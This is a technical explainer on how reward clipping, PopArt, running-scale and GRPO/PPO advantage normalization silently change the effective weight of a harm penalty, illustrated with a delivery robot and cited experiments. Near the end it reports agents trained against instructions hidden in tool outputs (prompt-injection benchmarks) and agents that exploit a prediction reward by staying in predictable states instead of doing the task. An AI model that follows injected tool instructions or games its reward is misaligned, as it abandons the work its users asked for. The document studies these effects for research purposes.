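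Pohlen and colleagues tested their agent on 42 Atari games, using recorded human play to help it learn. The version with a larger network beat an average human on 40 of them. In tests on six games, the agent scored significantly worse when they removed the compression or replaced it with PopArt. They suggest that PopArt may have performed poorly because the human recordings contained large rewards from the start, before its running statistics had adapted.

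Compression preserves the order of harms but changes their ratios. One parcel becomes 0.42, a bump 0.75, a fall 3.8 and an injury 15.2. An injury now counts about 36 times as much as a parcel, instead of 200 times.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that compressing returns with f does not change the best policy when each action has only one possible outcome, because f never reverses the order of two returns. When outcomes are uncertain, the critic averages the compressed values, and the best policy can change.

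Suppose the robot can wait, for a return of 0, or take a shortcut that delivers one parcel 99% of the time and causes an injury 1% of the time. The shortcut's average return is 0.99·1 − 0.01·200 = −1.01, so the robot should wait. After compression, the average is 0.99·0.424 − 0.01·15.18 = +0.27, so the robot takes the shortcut. It would accept an injury risk of up to about 2.7%, whereas the designer's weights allow only about 0.5%.

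In this choice, the effective weight on an injury is 0.36 instead of 2. The weight also changes with the return the robot expects, because f is steeper near zero. If the robot expects another 100 parcels whichever route it takes, the shortcut gives a return of 101 or −100. After compression, the extra parcel adds 0.06 and the injury subtracts 20.1, so the effective weight rises to about 3.4. The weight on uncertain harm can therefore drift as the robot learns to deliver more, even though f has no running scale.

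Dann and Thangarajah showed that compression also works poorly when rewards grow very large within a single task. They built a game in which an agent that scored 10 points at Pong moved on to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. An agent with compression made some progress in Atlantis, while one with PopArt made almost none. Both essentially failed at a version of Pong in which rewards doubled in size with each point the agent scored.

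Their own method splits each reward into parts between −1 and 1, learns a return for each part, and adds the returns back together with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on. For example, a reward of 6.5 becomes 1·1 + 2·1 + 4·0.875. This method did markedly better on both games. The weighted sum also recovers the full value of a harm penalty, so an injury would still cancel the reward for 200 parcels.

### What to check in the code

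The designer should find every clip in the training code and note whether it comes before or after the code combines task reward and harm. The search should include the critic's loss, because DQN also clips the critic's error, the gap between its prediction and the target, to between −1 and 1. In the shortcut example, an injury would then lower the prediction no more than an error of 1 would. Even with the reward clip removed, the critic would settle on a value of about 0.99 for the shortcut, although the true average is −1.01. At 0.99, the upward pull on the prediction, 0.99·(1 − 0.99), roughly balances the downward pull from injuries, 0.01·1.

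The next check is how often each clip takes effect. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language-model agents with rewards for intermediate steps, the clip took effect on 0.4% to 5.2% of turns. The paper also checked whether agents were learning to exploit the clip, and found that clipping removed slightly more credit than it added over 57,600 training episodes on one benchmark.

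For harm, the designer should calculate this fraction separately for each term and only over steps where the term is not zero. If the robot causes 10 injuries in 100,000 steps and the code clips all of them, every injury loses part of its penalty, but the overall clip fraction is only 0.01%. It also helps to calculate the share of the penalty that clipping removes, which would be 90% for each injury with VecNormalize and a running scale of 2.

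Finally, the designer should convert the cut-off to original units and compare it with w·h for the most severe harm that the agent should still distinguish. With a limit of ±10, a weight of 2 and a worst harm of 100, the running scale must be at least 20. This comparison needs the raw rewards, which VecNormalize provides through `get_original_reward`. `unnormalize_reward` only multiplies the clipped value by the current scale, so at a scale of 2 it would return −20 for an injury whose penalty was 200.

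## Tracking running reward scales and PopArt during training

The effective harm weight and the clipping threshold can both depend on a running scale, so predicting either requires tracking that scale. Some training code divides each reward by a running standard deviation of returns. PopArt instead normalizes the critic's targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. It changes the weight on harm only if the code passes normalized quantities from separate critics to the policy.

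### Dividing rewards by a running scale

The code keeps a discounted sum of the rewards so far:

F_t = γ·F_{t−1} + R_t.

It then updates the mean of this sum, μ, and the mean of its square, ν, and computes the running scale s from them:

μ_t = (1 − β_t)·μ_{t−1} + β_t·F_t

ν_t = (1 − β_t)·ν_{t−1} + β_t·F_t²

s_t = √(ν_t − μ_t²).

The agent learns from R_t/s_t. The code uses the mean only to compute the standard deviation.

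The step size β sets the weight of the newest value. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that with β_t = 1/t the statistics are plain averages of all values since training began, whereas a constant β gives recent values more weight.

Plain averages lag far behind changes in the policy. Suppose the standard deviation of F is 2 for the first million steps and then jumps to 20 because the robot has learned to deliver faster, while the mean stays the same. The running scale takes another 320,000 steps to reach 10 and 4.2 million to reach 18. It falls more slowly than it rises, because the largest values dominate an average of squares. If the standard deviation instead drops from 20 to 2 after a million steps, the scale takes another 3.1 million steps to fall to 10. Gymnasium's warning about recent policy changes describes this lag.

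The plain average's lag dampens drift in the weight on harm. Suppose the code normalizes only the harm penalty, and the standard deviation of harm falls from 4 to 0.5 after a million steps. An up-to-date scale would raise the effective weight to 4. Nine million steps later, the plain average still gives a scale of about 1.35 and an effective weight of about 1.5. The weight then depends on how clumsy the robot was at the start of training. If an engineer restarts the run from a checkpoint without restoring the statistics, the weight could jump from 1.5 to 4.

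### How one injury moves the scale

With a constant step size, old behaviour loses its influence on the scale faster, but single events also change the scale more. Published step sizes for PopArt, which uses the same update equations, differ by a factor of about 33. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) used 0.0003, *Return-based Scaling* used 0.001 in its PopArt tests, and *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) used 0.01.

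Suppose the running scale is 2 and the mean is 0 when the robot causes an injury, which adds a single value of −200. Later values vary as they did before the injury.

| Step size β | Scale right after the injury | Updates until the scale is within 10% of 2 again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | about 610 |
| 0.001 | 6.6 | about 3,900 |
| 0.0003 | 4.0 | about 8,900 |

If the code uses one scale for the combined reward, the robot learns more slowly for a while, but a bump still cancels two deliveries. If harm has its own scale, and that scale jumps from 2 to 20 just after the robot has hurt someone, the weight on harm falls to a tenth of what it was.

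Van Hasselt and colleagues update the statistics before using them to normalize the target. They prove that this order keeps the normalized target's magnitude at or below √((1 − β)/β), where β is the step size, however large the raw target is. The limit is about 10 for β = 0.01 and about 58 for β = 0.0003.

This protects the network from a huge update, but it also acts like a soft clip on rare harm. With a step size of 0.01, the injury enters as −9.9, and a harm ten times worse would enter as −9.95. One delivery normally enters as 1/2 = 0.5, so the injury cancels about 20 deliveries in that update instead of 200. Later deliveries also count for less until the scale comes back down, which partly offsets the injury's reduced weight.

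Hessel and colleagues train the networks first and update the statistics afterwards. The injury therefore enters training at the old scale, as −200/2 = −100, which is 200 times the size of a delivery. This order preserves that ratio but exposes the network to a much larger update. They mention that the reverse order would rescale updates sooner, but they found it unnecessary in their experiments, none of which involved a harm penalty.

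### PopArt step by step

Engineers normalize the critic's targets because large targets disturb the whole network. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, updates to the lower layers under plain gradient descent grow with the square of the target's size. Dividing the targets by a running scale removes this effect, but it also changes what the critic's output means each time the scale is updated.

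PopArt solves this by adjusting the critic's last layer. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Let z be the features that the earlier layers compute, and let k and b be the last layer's weights and bias. The critic's normalized output is n = k·z + b, and its prediction in original units is v = s·n + μ. For each new target G, the algorithm works as follows:

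1. It updates μ and s with the equations above, using G in place of F.
2. It rescales the last layer: k_new = (s_old/s_new)·k and b_new = (s_old·b + μ_old − μ_new)/s_new.
3. It trains n towards the normalized target (G − μ_new)/s_new.

Suppose the mean is 4, the scale is 2, and the critic's normalized output for the lobby is 0.5, the sum of k·z = 0.3 and b = 0.2. The prediction is 2·0.5 + 4 = 5 deliveries. New data then move the mean to 6 and the scale to 4. Without the second step, the same output would now predict 4·0.5 + 6 = 8 deliveries, although the critic has learned nothing new about the lobby. The second step changes k·z to 0.15 and b to −0.4, so the output becomes −0.25 and the prediction remains 4·(−0.25) + 6 = 5.

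The second step therefore keeps the predictions steady, but the harm weight can still change because it depends on how the code uses the predictions.

### When PopArt reaches the policy

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt for agents that choose the action with the highest predicted value. With one critic for the combined reward, converting n to v multiplies every action's value by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

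In an actor-critic agent, the advantage carries the normalization to the policy. Hessel and colleagues update the policy in proportion to

(G − μ)/s − n.

Since n = (v − μ)/s, the normalized advantage (G − μ)/s − n equals (G − v)/s. The mean cancels, leaving the ordinary advantage divided by the running scale. If G is the return from r − w·h, dividing by s scales both terms equally, so the update changes size but the harm weight stays at w.

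The result is different when a designer trains one critic to predict deliveries and another to predict harm. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that normalizing each output separately can keep its natural size from affecting its importance in the loss, particularly when the outputs have different units. The harm critic then gets targets of a reasonable size even when harm is rare. The table shows how each arrangement affects a harm weight of 2 late in training, when the scales are 20 for deliveries and 0.5 for harm.

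| Critics | Signal that updates the policy | Effective harm weight |
|---|---|---|
| One, for the combined reward | (G − v)/s | 2 |
| Two, with normalized advantages | (G_r − v_r)/s_r − w·(G_h − v_h)/s_h | 80 |
| Two, converted to original units first | (G_r − v_r) − w·(G_h − v_h) | 2 |

In the shift where the robot pushes through the lobby, it makes five deliveries and bumps one person, while the critic predicted four deliveries and no harm. With converted outputs, the advantage is 1 − 2·1 = −1 at every stage of training. With normalized advantages, the same shift scores 1/2 − 2·1/4 = 0 early in training, when the scales are 2 and 4, so the update neither encourages nor discourages pushing through. Late in training, when the scales are 20 and 0.5, it scores 1/20 − 2·1/0.5 = −3.95.

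The third arrangement gives each critic well-sized targets without changing the trade-off between reward and harm. The code can still divide the combined advantage by a single number afterwards. To check existing code, an engineer can find the line that subtracts the weighted harm term and see whether both terms are back in their original units there. The use of PopArt elsewhere in the code doesn't show whether they are.

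### How far the scales move

Hessel and colleagues trained one network to play 57 Atari games, with a separate value output and separate statistics for each game. Without normalization, games with large returns dominated the updates. On unclipped scores, the agent without PopArt reached a median of 0.3% of human performance, and the agent with PopArt reached 107%. On clipped rewards, the figures were 60% and 111%. A third agent with separate value outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than the agent with neither, so the gain came from the rescaling rather than the extra outputs.

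The statistics differed widely between games. With unclipped rewards, the running mean passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling. The statistics also spanned several orders of magnitude within Crazy Climber and Q\*bert during training. They roughly followed the agent's score, including its temporary collapses in Q\*bert.

Under task-only normalization, a hundredfold rise in the task scale would raise the effective harm weight a hundredfold. A collapse like those in Q\*bert would lower the weight, so a robot that temporarily lost the ability to deliver would have a lower weight on harm until its deliveries recovered. A delivery robot's scale would probably vary less than Atari scores, where a skilled player can earn thousands of times more points than a beginner, but even a tenfold change would greatly alter the trade-off between deliveries and harm.

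Using separate reward scales can be less safe for harm than PopArt's success across games suggests. In that setting, each stretch of experience comes from one game, so an action in Bowling earns nothing in Q\*bert, and the scales mainly determine how much of the network's capacity each game gets. But when a delivery robot pushes through the lobby, the same action can produce both a delivery and a bump, so scaling their rewards separately determines how much a bump counts against a delivery.

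### Return-based scaling and rare, large penalties

Three years later, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) proposed a simpler alternative. It leaves the critic's targets in original units and divides the critic's errors by a scale σ, where

σ² = V[R] + V[γ]·E[G²].

V stands for variance and E for average. The discount factor has a variance because it drops to zero when an episode ends. The statistics cover all the data the agent has seen, so there is no step size to choose.

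The second term also keeps the scale from vanishing when an agent becomes very consistent. For the robot that makes exactly 30 deliveries on every shift, a scale based on shift totals would fall to zero. If those deliveries are evenly spread over 600 steps and rewards aren't discounted within the shift, the formula instead gives a σ of about 0.74.

The paper compared scaling methods on 57 Atari games with an agent called R2D2, mostly with one training run per game. Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference when the agent had a single value output. It brought a large improvement in a second version with ten outputs, which predicted clipped and unclipped rewards over five time horizons. PopArt also helped this second version and did nearly as well on some measures, but its median score was far lower. The researchers had not tuned PopArt's settings.

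Asterix shows how PopArt can fail. The game's six-digit score counter resets when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a single reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale jumped after these resets, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. With return-based scaling, both the size of the updates and learning remained stable. This is the Atari result closest to a rare, severe harm penalty, but it comes from a scoring quirk in one game.

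The paper also warns against dividing by a measure of recent errors, a method it describes as similar to PopArt. In a toy problem where the correct answer was always zero, ordinary training converged to zero. Rescaling the errors sped up training at first, but as the errors shrank, the rescaling amplified those that remained until the error jumped a thousandfold, and this cycle repeated indefinitely. A harm scale that shrinks as the robot becomes safer could likewise amplify small, chance differences in harm.

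Rescaling the errors has a further advantage for a designer with separate critics. The predictions stay in their original units, so r − w·h keeps its meaning, provided the scaling is applied only in the critic's loss. If the code also used the rescaled errors as advantages for the policy, the harm weight would change just as it does with normalized PopArt outputs.

### What Adam can and cannot absorb

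*Return-based Scaling* attributes the lack of improvement with a single output mainly to Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. If every reward becomes 1,000 times larger, the gradients of the critic's loss also grow, but Adam cancels most of that growth. Measurements on 12 games supported this for large losses, but losses below about 1 still led to smaller updates because Adam adds a small constant to the divisor. With optimizers that do not rescale gradients, the agent performed little better than chance at every learning rate the researchers tried.

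Adam could not balance the ten outputs, however, because it receives only their combined gradient. For the same reason, it cannot correct a harm weight that has drifted. Suppose that, for one parameter of the policy, the task reward contributes a gradient of +3 and each unit of harm weight contributes −1. At the intended weight of 2, the total is 3 − 2 = +1. If the weight has drifted to 4, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Adam can change the length of that step, but dividing by a positive number cannot change its sign, and Adam cannot recover the intended ratio from the sum.

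Adam can also hide the drift, since its updates stay about the same size while their direction changes. Adam rescales each parameter's update separately, so a parameter that affected only the harm term would move at about the same speed with a harm weight of 2 as with a weight of 20. In a policy network, however, most parameters affect both terms.

When two critics have separate networks, Adam can even out the scales because each parameter receives gradients from only one loss. This helps the critics learn, and the line of code that combines their predictions determines the policy's trade-off.

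### A test at three reward scales

In a 2026 preprint, Luo tested A2C with and without PopArt on Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and ran 12 random seeds for each combination. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
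| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt rescued the agent when rewards were very large but did not help when they were very small. Luo ruled out the scale's lower limit of 0.0001 as the cause by checking that the scale stayed above it throughout 12 runs at the lowest multiplier.

Another possible explanation is the step size. The original PopArt algorithm starts with a scale of 1. If Luo's code does too, a step size of 0.01 would bring the scale down to 0.001 only after about 1,375 of the 2,000 updates, even if all the targets were zero. But a single target of 1,000 would raise it to about 100. Luo did not test this explanation, but this asymmetry between rising and falling follows from the update equations. The asymmetry would also affect a separate harm scale, which would rise at the first serious accident and then take hundreds of updates to come down.

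Multiplying all the rewards by one number tests whether an agent can handle a change in overall reward scale. It does not measure the ratio between two reward terms, so an agent could pass at all three scales while its harm weight drifted.

### A penalty that brings its own scale

Some side-effect penalties have a scale built in. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, penalizes actions that change the agent's ability to reach goals other than its task. For each of these auxiliary goals, the agent estimates how well it could do after the action and how well it could do after waiting instead. One version of the penalty adds up the absolute differences and divides by the total for waiting:

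h = Σ|Q_i(action) − Q_i(wait)| / Σ Q_i(wait),

where Q_i is the estimated value for auxiliary goal i and the values are positive.

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary goals, since multiplying all the Q_i by 10 leaves the penalty unchanged. It does not rescale the task reward, so it works like harm-only normalization. It also makes the penalty depend on relative rather than absolute loss, so a loss of 1 counts as 0.1 where the agent's total is 10 and as 0.5 where the total is 2. The designer may want this. If the value estimates are fixed in advance, the penalty for a given action in a given state does not change.

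The penalty can change if the agent learns its estimates during training. Suppose the robot has learned to pursue one auxiliary goal, reaching its charger, with an estimated value of 2. Parking a trolley in a corridor would reduce this by 1, so the penalty is 0.5. Later the robot learns to reach four other places, each also worth 2, which the trolley does not obstruct. The total rises to 10 and the penalty falls to 0.1. The trolley blocks the charger as much as before, but a fifth as much task reward is now enough to offset the penalty. Dividing by a constant, such as the number of auxiliary goals, would avoid this drift, although the differences in the numerator would still change as the estimates improved.

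### Payments between agents

Concern for others can also take the form of payments. In experiments by Altmann and colleagues, tokens of fixed value lost their effect when the game's rewards changed size. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 whatever the other does, which is why the minimum token value is 1.

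With tokens of value x, two cooperators each get −1 + 2x. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 − x, and the cooperator gets −3 + x. Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if x is at least 1/3. Against a defector, this requires −3 + x to be at least −2, so x must be at least 1.

Multiplying the game's rewards by a factor c divides the ratio of token to reward by c, and normalizing their sum does not change that ratio. Over the 4,000 rounds of training, a linear increase in c cut the token's relative value to a fifth, and an exponential decay raised it about 55-fold. A stepwise schedule began with rewards ten times larger, so a token of 1 was too small from the first round. An agent could instead normalize its game rewards before adding the token. The token would then scale with c, but its weight would also drift whenever the players' behaviour changed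 the spread of their rewards.

Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, ties the payments to the rewards. An agent whose latest step went at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both adjust their rewards by that difference. When one player persistently defects, the difference is −3 − 0 = −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. If the payoffs grow fivefold, the difference becomes −15 and the outcome is the same in the new units. Normalizing the returns then removes the factor of five from both the rewards and the payments, so their invariance proof for normalized returns extends to DRIVE.

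In 20 runs per setting, three of the four reward schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE. The fourth repeatedly brought the rewards close to zero, which left almost no reward difference for agents to exchange. Cooperation dipped at those points and recovered quickly.

DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false reply can cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one. It also needs everyone's rewards to be in the same units. DRIVE could work with a penalty like the one in *Be Considerate*, which measures harm as the reward other agents lose, if a single factor rescales everyone's rewards. But a count of bumps does not grow when the robot's delivery rewards do, so the designer still has to decide how much a bump counts against delivery reward and keep the training code from changing that weight.

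## Tracking advantage normalization across batches and groups

Unlike a running scale, which includes old data, the standard deviation that PPO and GRPO use to standardize advantages comes only from the current samples. It therefore never lags behind the policy, but it can change sharply from one update to the next. Under GRPO, it also differs between start states within a single update. Both kinds of variation occur even when the written weight on harm is fixed. Methods such as Constrained GRPO also adjust that weight.

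### One divisor per batch or one per group

PPO divides all advantages in a minibatch by the same number, whichever situations the samples came from, while GRPO uses a separate divisor for each group of attempts from the same start state. GRPO has no critic, so it subtracts the group's average return instead of a predicted value.

Suppose a share p of attempts succeed and earn a task reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Harm is independent of success, has a standard deviation of 1, and is weighted by w = 0.1, so one success cancels ten units of harm. Because the two terms are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the combined reward is √(p(1 − p) + 0.1²). Pooled normalization divides both terms by this number. Separate normalization divides the task reward by √(p(1 − p)) and the harm by 1.

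| Success rate p | Pooled: task coefficient | Pooled: harm coefficient | Pooled: ratio | Separate: task coefficient | Separate: harm coefficient | Separate: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | none | 0.1 | none |

Under pooled normalization, the harm coefficient rises fivefold as the agent masters the task. The task coefficient rises by the same factor, so one success still cancels ten units of harm. Both coefficients are the same for an agent that nearly always fails, because p(1 − p) has the same value at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99.

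At p = 1, every attempt earns the same task reward, so subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining variation comes entirely from harm, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight w, leaving an advantage of −(h − mean of h)/s_h. Setting w = 0.001 therefore gives the same advantages as setting w = 0.1.

Under separate normalization, the harm coefficient stays at 0.1, but the amount of harm that one success cancels depends on the success rate p. It is 20 units at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.99. The effective weight on harm falls because a reward that can only be 0 or 1 varies less once the agent nearly always succeeds. For the delivery robot, the effective weight rose as the robot improved, because the number of deliveries per shift varied more.

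### Why a common factor still matters

GRPO's group factors again make harm count for less in the crowded lobby than in an empty corridor, where the task is easier. If the robot completes half its attempts from the lobby and 99% of those from the corridor, the harm coefficient is 0.20 in the lobby and 0.71 in the corridor. PPO uses one divisor for both places. If half the attempts start in each, and the critic predicts each place's average correctly, the harm coefficient is about 0.27 in both. PPO's coefficient would still rise towards 1 as the robot got better at crossing the lobby.

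Training code also adds terms to the objective that standardization does not change. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, and PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Hu and colleagues point out that the KL term keeps its original coefficient when a group's divisor changes.

The effect on behaviour can be large. Suppose two actions are equally good for the task, but one causes one more unit of harm. With a KL coefficient β and a constant harm coefficient c, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the more harmful action by exp(−c/β). For β = 0.2, this factor is 38% at p = 0.5, 3% at p = 0.99 and under 1% at p = 1. An agent that has mastered its task therefore moves much further from the reference model to avoid the same harm.

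If every attempt succeeds and the standard deviation of harm falls from 1 to 0.1, the harm coefficient rises from 1 to 10. A designer may welcome extra caution once the agent no longer needs to learn the task, but the designer did not choose how much caution to add, and it also applies to trivial differences in harm.

### Small groups can shift the exchange rate

The table above assumes a large sample. At p = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure, and in those groups the harm coefficient is 1. In a group with one failure, the harm coefficient is about 0.29 and the task coefficient is about 2.9.

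The ratio of the harm coefficient to the task coefficient is 0.1 in every group, but the effective harm weight averaged over many groups is about 0.33. This is because the policy can only learn about success from groups that contain a failure, where the task coefficient is 2.9, and it learns about harm mostly from groups without one, where the harm coefficient is 1. One success therefore cancels three units of harm instead of ten, even though all the attempts began from the same start state.

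This average changes during training. It is about 0.10 at p = 0.5 and 0.23 at p = 0.9. If the agent also becomes more careful, so that the standard deviation of harm falls to 0.1, the average at p = 0.99 reaches about 3, or 30 times the written weight. Larger samples reduce the problem because they are more likely to include a failure. With 64 independent attempts and a harm standard deviation of 1, the average at p = 0.99 would be about 0.14.

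### A length penalty that weakens on medium questions

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, encountered the changing harm coefficient while training a language model to solve mathematics problems with shorter answers. Their length penalty corresponds to the harm term. They wanted to penalize length more on easy questions than on hard ones, so they set the penalty's weight to α = 0.5·C, where C is the share of sampled answers that are correct.

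They derive the penalty's coefficient under pooled GRPO as

α/√(C(1 − C) + α²·σ_p²),

where σ_p is the standard deviation of the penalty within the group. This is the formula from the success-rate example with a weight that varies between questions. The penalty loses most strength on questions of medium difficulty, where correctness varies most. On questions that the model always answers correctly, α cancels and only 1/σ_p remains.

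One version of the penalty is already standardized within each group, so σ_p is 1. Suppose the model answers one question correctly in one of eight tries and another in seven of eight. The intended weights are 0.06 and 0.44, a sevenfold difference. After pooled normalization, the coefficients are about 0.19 and 0.80, roughly a fourfold difference.

The derivation assumes that length and correctness are independent. If a robot's hurried attempts succeeded more often but also caused more harm, the combined reward would vary less and both coefficients would be somewhat larger, but their ratio would not change.

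Chen and colleagues' remedy is separate normalization, which they call advantage weighting. They compared it with pooled normalization using GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and eight answers per question. As answers got shorter during training, models with advantage weighting kept a higher success rate at every penalty setting plotted, and they also did better in the final evaluation. The complete method performed so poorly without advantage weighting that Chen and colleagues left it out of the plot. With advantage weighting, the complete method averaged 50.2% accuracy and 6,097 tokens per answer, compared with 48.6% and 10,280 for the original model.

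The comparison at equal answer lengths is the informative one because the same α sets a different trade-off between correctness and length in each scheme. Binary correctness has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with a standardized length penalty, separate normalization at least halves the effective weight on length relative to correctness in any large group. At the same α, the run with separate normalization could score better just because its length penalty is lighter. The plotted curves suggest that separate normalization also helped the model learn, but they do not show that it preserved the trade-off that α specifies.

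In a preliminary test of the version with the standardized penalty, raising α still reduced both length and accuracy. Values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave average lengths of 5,988, 3,349 and 2,194 tokens and accuracies of 48.0%, 47.4% and 39.2%. A designer could find a suitable trade-off between the two by trying several values, but could not determine it from the formula alone.

### When one reward varies much more than another

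*MO-GRPO* proved that rewards that vary more dominate in pooled GRPO. Other work addresses this problem, as does MO-GRPO itself, which Hu and colleagues describe as automatically reweighting rewards according to their variances so that each has a balanced influence.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance directly in *Two is better than one*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward measured how many of seven sampled answers agreed with each other, and the other measured how confident the model was in the words it produced. Each reward had a weight of 0.5.

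The gradient from the confidence reward was 10 to 20 times larger than that from the agreement reward throughout training under pooled normalization, but the two were similar in size under separate normalization. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model with separate normalization peaked at 73.0% and still scored 67.2% after 280 steps, while the model with pooled normalization peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%.

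Each result comes from a single run and partly reflects which reward dominated. When Joarder and colleagues trained the same model on confidence alone, its score eventually fell to zero. The two rewards also had no natural common unit, so equal weights could hardly mean that one unit of agreement was worth one unit of confidence, and it was sensible to read them as giving each reward equal influence.

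*GDPO* compares the schemes on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software functions and fill in their inputs. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, and the format reward is 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Treatment of the rewards | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled normalization (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
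| Separate normalization (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Add the rewards, subtract the mean, do not divide | 29.3% | 0% |

Separate normalization gives modest gains, which shrink to 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format for a model twice the size. The last row matters more for a designer who wants to keep a fixed exchange rate between rewards. The method in that row keeps the same ratio between correctness and format as pooled GRPO in every group, yet the model never learned the format.

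Dividing by the standard deviation would explain the difference, although the experiment did not test this. In a group where all the answers are equally correct, the division scales any difference in format score to the same scale as correctness differences in other groups. Without it, the format difference is at most 1, while correctness differences in other groups can reach 6.

*GDPO* also shows how weakly a written weight can affect behaviour. Researchers training a model on mathematics with a limit on answer length reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. The share of answers over the limit barely changed under either scheme, and on the hardest problems it rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering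 its weight had a steadier effect. If a harm penalty is similarly easy to avoid, its effective weight could halve without visibly changing the agent's behaviour.

### Changing only the common factor

Hu and colleagues keep the pooled sum but change its divisor. In ordinary GRPO, the divisor depends mostly on whichever reward varies most. In their illustration, a reward almost unrelated to the other two supplied 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO instead adds up all the correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself, and divides the pooled sum by the square root of that total. It leaves out any reward that does not vary within the group.

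The divisor is √2 when two independent rewards both vary and 1 when only one does. In the success-rate example, the harm coefficient is therefore about 0.07 in groups with both successes and failures and 0.1 in groups where every attempt has the same outcome. Under ordinary GRPO, it rises to 1 when every attempt has the same outcome. The drawback is that CorrGRPO's advantages scale with the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes them ten times larger but leaves GRPO's unchanged.

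Within any one group, CorrGRPO and GRPO push the policy in the same direction, but training with them gave different results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of test problems, compared with 15.8% when trained with GRPO.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a trade-off between completing a task and avoiding harm. A tool-using agent earned 1 point for completing a user's task and 1 point for not carrying out malicious instructions hidden in the tools' outputs. On test cases from AgentDojo, the training environment, CorrGRPO raised task completion under attack from 67% to 84% for one model and from 80% to 83% for another. The rate of successful attacks against these models also rose, from 0% to 1.5% and from 0.3% to 1.3%. A third model completed slightly fewer tasks, and slightly fewer attacks against it succeeded. On a separate benchmark,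 InjecAgent, attacks succeeded less often against all three models.

Both methods weighted the two rewards equally in every group, so the AgentDojo results suggest that changing the common factor alone can shift the balance between usefulness and safety. But the changes in attack rate are small enough that chance could also explain them.

### When every attempt fails

A weight can also cancel at the start of training, before the agent has learned to succeed. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task. It also earned a small reward for predicting its next observation, equal to the change in its prediction score from one step to the next multiplied by a weight λ of 0.1. Over an episode, these prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1, or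 1% of the reward for success.

When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them. Let s be an attempt's total change in prediction score. Its advantage is then

λ·(s − mean of s)/(λ·σ_s) = (s − mean of s)/σ_s,

where σ_s is the standard deviation of s. The coefficient λ has disappeared. This holds as long as the prediction reward varies much more than everything else that differs within the group, which in Wang's setup included a small penalty for invalid actions.

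Wang tested λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in every case, with no trend, and all three agents ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly. This behavior is called the "dark room" problem, after the puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not sit in a dark room forever. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to that of agents trained without the prediction reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly.

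Removing the same division fixed Wang's agents but left the *GDPO* model unable to produce the right format. When the main reward doesn't vary, the division strengthens whichever term still does. In *GDPO* that term was correct formatting, which the designers wanted, while in Wang's experiments it was a prediction score that the agents could exploit.

A harm penalty would receive the same boost. Suppose the robot fails every delivery from the lobby early in training. The failed attempts with the least harm get the highest advantages, and those are probably the ones in which the robot hardly moved. It could learn to stay in its charging dock before it has made any deliveries, and lowering w from 2 to 0.02 would not help. Once the robot never moves, harm stops varying and the penalty no longer affects the advantages, but the robot then has no successes to learn from. Wang's reward kept varying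 during the collapse, and Wang identifies this continued variation as the source of the danger. A penalty that quickly settles at zero might therefore do less damage, though Wang did not test a harm penalty.

### What each side of the dispute measures

Chen and colleagues conclude that pooled normalization distorts the weight on a penalty, while Hu and colleagues observe that it preserves the relative weights. Both conclusions follow from the same formula. Chen and colleagues track the penalty's own coefficient, which rises from 0.20 to 1 in the success-rate example, and Hu and colleagues track its ratio to the task coefficient, which stays at 0.1.

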